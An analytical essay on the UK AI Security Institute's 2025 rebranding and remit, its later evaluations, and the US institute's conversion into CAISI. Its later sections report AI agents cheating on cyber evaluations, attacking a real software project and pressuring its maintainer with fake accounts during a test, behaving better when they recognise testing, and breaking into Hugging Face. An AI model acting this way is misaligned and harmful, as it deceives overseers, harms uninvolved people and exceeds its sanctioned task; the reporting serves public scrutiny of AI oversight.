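The phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" makes the exclusion sound more natural than it is. Researchers can measure a difference in career advice without settling any political dispute, as the institute had done, although someone must still judge whether the difference is unfair. Kyle's argument for keeping scientists out of politics is therefore a poor reason to stop the measurements.

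The government ruled out work on both bias and freedom of speech. The institute had studied bias, but it had apparently never planned to study freedom of speech, which was not among the founding paper's priorities. The pairing resembles JD Vance's promise in Paris, three days earlier, to keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship. None of the British documents explains why the government mentioned free speech.

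The exclusion was also narrower than some readers thought. The documents do not rule out work on misinformation, psychological effects or jobs, although Meyer wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". A year later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was supporting a new government unit on AI and the future of work, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records.

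### Risks from "the models themselves"

The press release does not mention loss of control, and several early readers concluded that the institute had dropped the subject. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as devoted to countering cyber threats.

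The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected to the change on principle in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety usually means preventing harm in general, while security implies an adversary. The group argued that the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", although AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. A system that malfunctions while running a power grid or a water supply could do enormous damage without an attacker. The group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane itself.

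This is a good argument against limiting the institute's remit to misuse, but Kyle had not announced such a limit. In the Munich speech where he announced the new name, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He also said that losing control of advanced systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Few ministers in any government had used stronger language about the danger.

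Ten days later, Kyle made the same point more calmly when he wrote to Onwurah. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, and the country could not ignore them as it deployed AI in the economy and in critical infrastructure. The written statement contains the same warning, followed by a description of the institute as "critical to this mission". The new name therefore did not limit the institute's remit to human attackers.

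The documents give less detail on how much effort this part of the remit would get. Work on crime got a new team and a partner ministry, and research on dual-use science had the support of a defence laboratory, but Kyle announced nothing comparable for loss of control.

Ministers still included risks from autonomous AI when they described the institute's work. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in Kyle's former department, listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Two months later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute's job was to build evidence on models that behave in unintended ways, including the possibility of losing control of them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

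### Growth and the agreement with Anthropic

Kyle presented the change as part of economic policy. A month earlier, the government had endorsed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations for spreading AI through the economy and public services that it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology adviser. In Munich, Kyle argued that none of the benefits of AI would arrive unless the government dealt with the risks, because businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. He also assured companies that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access".

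In the plan, Clifford had recommended that the government expand the institute's research on model evaluations, foundational safety and "societal resilience". The UK government agreed in its response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It also promised to consult on legislation about the most powerful models and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body, which is one established by an act of Parliament. The four February documents don't mention societal resilience or the proposed change in the institute's legal status.

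The lack of a statute may have mattered more than the removal of "safety" from the institute's name. An act could have fixed the institute's remit in law. As long as it is part of a department, a minister can change its priorities in a speech, as Kyle did. Asked about a statutory footing in February 2026, Narayan said he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design, since its access to unreleased models was already unmatched. The institute still describes itself on its website as a directorate of the department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in November that it also depends on the goodwill of companies for access to their models.

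One of those companies was Anthropic. Kyle had signed an agreement with Dario Amodei on 13 February, and the government announced it in the same press release as the new name. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) set out plans to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The institute and Anthropic would also continue their joint research on AI's capabilities and security risks. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not restrict the government's later purchasing decisions.

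The government also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on conversations with the company's Claude models to show how people use AI at work. The index is useful evidence about AI's social effects that outsiders could hardly collect, but it comes from a company with an interest in the conclusions and covers only its own users.

The same department was now testing Anthropic's models and seeking the company's help with growth. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the use of frontier models in defence, where the models' weaknesses could expose sensitive data. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted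 evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. She did not name Anthropic, but her concern about partnerships fits this arrangement. Nothing in the memorandum shows that the partnership softened any test, though it gave ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with a company whose cooperation the institute already needed.

### The objection and the government's answer

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against the change. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him at length. He accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope with no clear plan for anyone else to take it up. He also asked who would study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent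 reported that he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against a technology the government wanted people to adopt.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would settle the matter among themselves.

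Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but it had not replied by the time his article appeared. Kyle answered in his letter and written statement ten days after the announcement. He said the department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. This addressed Birtwistle's point that no plan was visible, but Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias, as the institute had been doing.

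Birtwistle and Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report for different purposes. Birtwistle cited its finding that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination, while Kyle cited it on loss of control. Both claimed public support, but Kyle's letter gives no evidence for the "public expectations" he mentions, and Birtwistle's statement, as Say quotes it, gives no evidence either.

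A better defence of the narrower remit than public opinion is that the institute is small and should do the work that others cannot. In 2024 it said it could not evaluate every released model and would work where it could add most value. Some security tests require secret knowledge, so only a government can run them, while universities and charities can study bias in any model on the market. Under its founding paper, the institute was to concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. Kyle also made a point about legitimacy when he told the Munich audience that the staff "are not politicians – nor should they be".

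This defence is reasonable if someone else does the work the institute leaves out. Outside researchers rarely get to examine a model before its release, so they usually find bias only after the public has begun to use it. The government was also pushing at least one alternative body towards security. The founding paper had named the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, among those whose work on societal effects the new body would build on. By July 2025 Kyle had proposed that it, too, shift towards national security, defence and sovereignty, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Limited capacity had also become a weaker excuse. Kyle boasted in Munich that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks.

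Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, thought the institute was still too preoccupied with danger. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect good practice in using the technology. Bhatti and Hogarth wanted very different things from the institute, but both saw more continuity in its work than Birtwistle did.

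### Whose idea was it?

Many observers attributed the change to American influence. Meyer wrote that Britain appeared to be falling into step with President Trump, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on an international law blog, described the change as alignment with new American priorities. The exclusion of bias and free speech supports this explanation, as does the timing, since Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement that same week. Kyle's language about loss of control is harder to explain this way, because Vance had just played down safety in Paris. Britain also renamed its institute four months before the Americans renamed theirs, and the Center for AI Policy expected that the United States might copy Britain. American influence plausibly explains what Kyle said about bias, but it does not explain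 the rest of the remit well.

Another minister, Narayan, gave a different account from Kyle's when Onwurah asked him about the name in February 2026. He warned that his information was second-hand, because the decision had come before his time. According to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AI increasingly had implications for national security and that the institute was increasingly concentrating on them. He was also sure that the name had helped to attract certain kinds of recruits, and noted that the institute's new leaders had experience of national security assessments. Kyle had told Parliament that the name described what the team had always done. Narayan's account of a shift in its work fits the institute's record better.

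The argument continued a month later in a Lords debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, accused the government of shifting its language from "safety" to "growth" and asked why it would not bring forward safety duties in an AI bill. Baroness Lloyd replied, without mentioning the institute, that a planned scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules would have safeguards for fundamental rights and safety.

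## What the UK institute assessed after the change

In May 2025, less than three months after Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. The agenda covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skills that could also help someone build a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The first three match the cyberattacks, weapons and crimes in the February press release, while the other three go well beyond it.

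Under "autonomous systems", the institute planned to study whether models could get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they were inclined to try. It also set up research on two remedies, control and alignment. Control means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it cannot do serious damage even if its aims are bad, and alignment means making its aims match what people intend. In February the Center for AI Policy had feared that the institute would study only harms with a human culprit, but the agenda also covered harms that AI systems might cause on their own.

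The institute called societal resilience a new activity for 2025. Staff would track how businesses and individuals use AI, and look for dangers such as overreliance on it, economic trouble from changes in the labour market, and unstable markets when many AI agents interact. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Michael Birtwistle had asked who would study AI's effects on jobs, and the institute would now do some of that work.

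No section of the agenda deals with bias or discrimination. The closest item is a planned study of whether a model's advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing. In its earlier test of career advice, the institute had instead examined whether the advice was fair.

### What the institute published

The AI Security Institute's list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, gives a rough picture of how its work changed. The table groups the posts based on their titles and one-line summaries. Some posts would fit in two rows, so small differences mean little.

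| Main subject | February 2024 to the renaming | Renaming to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including alignment and control | 2 | 18 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Safeguards, open models and attacks on AI systems | 1 | 7 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Work, everyday use and other effects on society | 1 | 4 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
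| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, partnerships and general reports | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Loss of control grew more than any other subject, from 2 of 25 posts to 18 of 72, and became the largest, although the institute's new name suggested it would get less attention. The institute's grants reflect the same priority. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects on alignment, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. Its earlier grants for "systemic safety", which covered effects on society, went to 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

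The institute also began to cover crime, as Kyle had promised. It described its work with partners to prevent AI-generated child abuse images, and it built a method for measuring how much text-based models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

The institute published two tests for bias under its old name, one of career advice and one of image generators. Bias has a zero in both columns because the institute described those tests inside a general post on evaluations, and none of the later summaries mentions bias.

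Blog posts are a poor measure of the institute's effort. They are nearly useless for chemistry and biology, because the institute deliberately left dual-use science out of its published agenda, citing the sensitivity of the work. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had deepened its chemical and biological tests, along with those on cyberattacks and alignment. The small number of chemistry and biology posts in the table therefore reflects secrecy more than neglect. Work on bias needs no such secrecy, so the absence of posts about it is better evidence that the work had stopped.

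The AI Security Institute's fullest public account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, but it had mostly shared the results with officials and AI companies. The report has separate chapters on loss of control and on societal impacts, so the published results still covered the broad agenda.

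The AI Security Institute's main finding was that models had improved quickly. In 2023 they could complete cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete some that usually require an expert with ten years or more. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40%. Safeguards had also improved, but unevenly across companies and types of misuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. The societal chapter of the institute's report covers people who turn to AI for political information or emotional support, and AI agents in finance.

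The institute published a selection of combined results. These are good evidence of a trend but less useful for judging how dangerous a particular company's model is. The institute's reports on single models are better for that, and most of them are about cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks

When the institute published its agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, some hard enough to challenge an expert. It also had specialists question models by hand, since automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model. To improve its testing, it planned to build simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack, and to compare novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. The institute's 2023 work with Trail of Bits lacked that comparison.

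By March 2026 the AI Security Institute had run seven models on two simulated networks. A month later it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks.

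Mythos's success on the simulated network shows that a model can connect many separate steps without help, which the older tests of single tasks could not measure. It does not prove that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company, because the network had no defenders watching it and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone. This length was at first doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That is a rise from almost threefold growth per year to more than fivefold. The institute added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster. It measured this on what it called a "narrow cyber suite", so the exact rate may not hold for other kinds of attack.

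Two of the institute's other findings make any single score harder to interpret. In July 2026 it found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes a test in an unintended way may look better at the task than it is. The institute also found that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so tests with a tight limit understate what a rich attacker could do. These errors are in opposite directions but do not necessarily cancel out.

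Kyle had told the institute to test open models as well as closed ones. In July 2026 it compared the cyber skills of recent open models with those of the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

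The gap between closed and open models matters because anyone with a copy of an open model can easily retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a closed model can carry out an attack today, defenders have about half a year before a model without working safeguards can do the same. Governments can plan around that estimate, which supports the claim that the institute became more useful on security after 2025.

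### Persuasion

On 4 December 2025, *Science* published the institute's largest study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). The study reported three experiments with 76,977 people. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made.

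In the experiments, extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring messages to each person and making models bigger, which many people had worried about, mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

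If, as these results suggest, training and instructions affect persuasiveness more than size does, someone could make a small model more persuasive than the newest chatbot is with its ordinary settings. The institute mostly studies the most advanced models, and tests of new models before release would not detect this.

The institute also studied subtler forms of influence. It examined how chatbots affect voters who use them for political information. It also found that the wording of a question affects sycophancy, or how much a model tells users what they want to hear. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering five languages and both text and speech.

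The AI Security Institute explained why persuasion stayed in its remit, but not why discrimination was dropped. Its agenda warned that AI could manipulate people or subtly steer them, which would erode individual autonomy and, at scale, create "large-scale social instability". The institute also linked persuasion to its other subjects. A persuasive model could trick employees into helping with a cyberattack, and the institute described a model's ability to read and manipulate people as a critical step towards loss of control.

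The agenda gives no reason for leaving discrimination out, but it does give general criteria for choosing subjects: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced models make it worse, and a government body is well placed to work on remedies. Discrimination arguably fails the second test, because simple systems discriminate too. But millions of people now ask chatbots for advice, and if the advice is worse for poorer users, the harm is certainly widespread. The institute's persuasion work is also close to the political subjects that Kyle wanted its scientists to avoid, since participants in the *Science* study argued about politics with a machine. The criteria therefore do not explain very well why the institute studies persuasion but leaves out discrimination, and Kyle's instruction of February 2025 is a better explanation.

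### A test that reached real people

During a routine cyber evaluation the institute ran in July 2026, AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took what the institute later called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". They submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

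The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would not have been using the same version. But nobody had told the model to attack that project. The project was real, whereas the company, manager and money were all invented when Apollo Research showed a model trading on an insider tip and lying about it three years earlier, in 2023.

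The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The failure was therefore not simply a result of the model mistaking the target for part of the exercise or not knowing that an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

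Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. In September the institute also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models, although only in simulations.

People could still shut the agents down, so all this falls short of full loss of control. But it is much closer than anything in the institute's earlier evidence. As recently as December 2025, according to techUK, its Trends Report found growing skills related to autonomy but no sign of harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

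The incident also reflects badly on the institute, which was meant to protect the public from dangerous AI but let a model with its safeguards off reach strangers on the internet. The institute disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

### Access to models

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, according to a Press Association story carried by AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute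 was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, making it available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

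The American government soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give the British early access. The interruption had lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

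Until then, critics had mostly worried that the institute depended on the goodwill of companies. The September episode showed that it also depended on the goodwill of the American government. A British law requiring developers to hand over models would help with the first problem but do less about the second, because an American company might then have to choose between the two governments.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers of AI, and that it do more research on how to verify AI developers' claims and trace what agents do. They concede that helping firms in this way would go beyond the institute's remit as a security research body and would need a political decision. The advice is sensible as insurance, but it can't replace early access, because if testers find a dangerous ability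 only after release, other people already have it.

### Answering to Parliament

In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute. The committee was finishing an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, one of the subjects the institute had taken on in 2025. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He said that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

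The committee spent two months trying to get a date for a meeting with the institute. Byrne's letter gives only the committee's side, and the institute, which had just had a difficult summer, had not refused to meet. Still, elected representatives need some way to question an institute that keeps many of its results secret.

Three days earlier, the chair of the Commons science committee had written to the government about another incident from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the letter, published by the UK Parliament, the chair asked what companies must report after such an incident, whether developers test their systems well enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. Those questions were for ministers to answer, since the institute cannot require companies to report anything.

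### Loss of control returns to ministers' speeches

Kyle spoke of losing control of AI in February 2025, and ministers occasionally mentioned the danger afterwards but rarely made policy about it. In February 2026 an MP or peer asked how the government defined loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the danger mainly as a concern of experts. He replied that models might behave in unintended ways and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, according to Parallel Parliament.

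On 12 October 2026, the day after the news that American developers could share their models again, the government announced a set of measures on AI risk. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) refers to "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The press release for the renaming had not mentioned the subject at all. Now the government said it would:

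- explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control
- work out with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents
- look at how companies and others could identify and report near misses
- support work on AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems
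- use frontier models more widely to defend government systems, after two pilots that found and fixed over a thousand possible weaknesses

Only the last of these measures was ready to expand. For the others, the government promised to explore, look at or prepare something, and left the details to later talks with parliamentarians and technical experts. Narayan was firmer with the companies, telling them "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no measure on the list would let a minister enforce that.

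In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech that accompanied the announcement, Narayan (2026) also discussed social harms, including a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned ban on social media for under-16s. Narayan presented these as matters for legislation, and instead gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. The speech is broader than Kyle's in Munich, but it doesn't widen the institute's remit to include discrimination.

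The institute made its strongest public statement seven weeks later, in a letter its directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. Both the institute and Downing Street published it the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors' main conclusion, which they called highly uncertain, was that AI's capabilities could on the current course outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their reasoning that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and so the prospect of AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable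 evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

That last point is easier to defend than the forecast. Nobody can yet measure how close AI is to improving itself unaided, and the directors' doubts were justified. But the institute had direct evidence that the techniques could fail, because it had spent two years testing safeguards, and in July a model in one of its own tests had attacked a real project.

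Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, on 30 November. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Those attacks are evidence of misuse, which would be dangerous even if every AI system obeyed its user. They make the case for security more urgent, but they provide little evidence about whether people are losing control of AI.

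In 2025 Kyle had announced the institute's new name and remit, and its staff had adapted their work to them. In 2026 the staff reached a conclusion first, and the prime minister then repeated it to Parliament. The letter gave Burnham a government source for a claim that might otherwise have sounded like science fiction, though it was not the only influence on him. In September he had faced questions about an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

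Burnham wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. Its principles would include human control, transparency, independent verification and sharing the benefits. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls it the Manchester Compact and adds that countries would have to report incidents. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders met in November 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees a chance for Britain to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China take part. Both countries belong to the G20, and the companies whose models the institute most needs to test are American.

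## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Over the previous several months, the institute had lost its director and expected to lose most of its staff.

### From January to June

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a notice to Congress. The order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) explains. Without it, the institute depended even more on what companies chose to share. But revoking the order did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates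 slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the job. In a farewell post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), she called the institute's mission "vital to the future of AI innovation". The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head. The institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit the week after Kelly left.

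On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to cut 497 people and that this would leave the institute "gutted". DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was targeting federal employees who were still on probation, usually those in their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. A day later, Axios (2025) left open whether the administration objected to the institute's work or simply found its staff the easiest to fire.

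The actual cuts were much smaller. According to Axios (2025), NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them from offices that handled semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff. *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) reported that the institute had "so far been spared" because of resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. It also confirmed that xAI, Musk's own AI company, had signed an unannounced agreement under Biden to work with the institute. Some former officials took the agreement as a good sign for the institute's survival.

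Testing continued in the meantime. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said the American and British institutes had both tested the model beforehand. Early reports that the administration had emptied the American institute were therefore wrong, although the dismissal figures leave out people who, like Kelly, left without being fired.

The idea of renaming the institute predated the administration's plans. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and members of both parties had backed such a change before. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had settled on a name that still contained "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities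 as before, including international work. Five days later, "safety" was gone from the name. If Axios' sources were right, officials had been willing to keep the word until the last week, which is a reason to doubt that its removal reflected a long-planned change in what the body would test.

### Six tasks

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would make sure AI systems met national security standards. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory.

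Lutnick's complaint is also a strange description of the institute, which had no power to limit anyone. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 even said that testing should, as appropriate, protect rights including freedom of expression. The complaint fits Biden's executive order better, which imposed duties on companies, but Trump had revoked that order in January.

The six tasks that follow in the statement are worded more calmly. The table compares them with the institute's earlier work and with the instructions in Biden's memorandum.

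| Task in June 2025 | Closest earlier task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards | Guidance on safety, security and trustworthiness | Continued, with security as the only stated aim |
| Make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | The same | Continued, with a shorter list of risks |
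| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Methods for measuring models' general capabilities | Mostly new |
| Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI | No direct equivalent | New |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS task force | Continued |
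| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international AI standards | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | New purpose |

The tasks that continued changed little, even in wording. In the White House memorandum, Biden had made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and Lutnick made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" for the same purpose. Biden's list of risks for unclassified tests began with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and Lutnick named the same three in the same order. He did not list nuclear weapons, but the Department of Energy was already responsible for testing AI for nuclear risks.

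Lutnick left out the next item on Biden's list, "system autonomy". He also left out Biden's instruction to consider discrimination, privacy and other civil rights where appropriate, and the guidance Biden had wanted on societal risks such as harassment. Biden had also included "other risks as appropriate", which let the institute add to the list. Biden had repeatedly specified tests before release, whereas Lutnick did not say when the centre should test a model. This omission may mean little, because the agreements with companies still allowed early testing.

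The two new tasks on foreign AI extend the institute's technical work. Biden's memorandum had also dealt with foreign threats, but mainly with spies and saboteurs who might steal American AI or disrupt its supply chain. Lutnick wanted to know what could go wrong when Americans use an adversary's model. Such a model might contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its maker or someone else take control, or it might subtly promote a foreign government's views. Testing for these problems is sensible, especially when businesses can download Chinese models cheaply. But American models can have hidden behaviour too. Lutnick promised in general terms to look for vulnerabilities in American systems, but the task of searching for "covert, malicious behavior" covered only adversaries' systems.

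The task on foreign regulation is diplomacy rather than assessment. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* called it a new international focus. According to Nextgov, the old institute had also wanted a level playing field for companies abroad, but had pursued it by talking to allies about common approaches. Now the centre had to argue against other governments' rules, as JD Vance had done in Paris. This creates an awkward incentive, because if the centre found that an American model could help someone build a weapon, foreign regulators could use that finding to defend their rules.

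The new name doesn't describe these six tasks well. "Innovation" appears in none of them and "standards" in two. Most of the tasks concern security. The guidelines cover the security of AI systems, the tests cover national security, and most of the partner agencies Lutnick named work on defence, intelligence or domestic security. Based on the tasks alone, the name "AI Security Institute" would have suited the American body better than the British one that uses it, which also studies emotional reliance on chatbots.

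Lutnick explained the name that evening at a gala in Washington, describing the centre as "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised the voluntary American approach to cybersecurity standards and called for a similar "light-touch model" in AI, which other countries would follow. "Standards" therefore seems to describe how the government wanted to treat companies, and "innovation" what it hoped to gain, but the name gives little indication of which dangers the staff would look for.

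### What counts as a demonstrable risk

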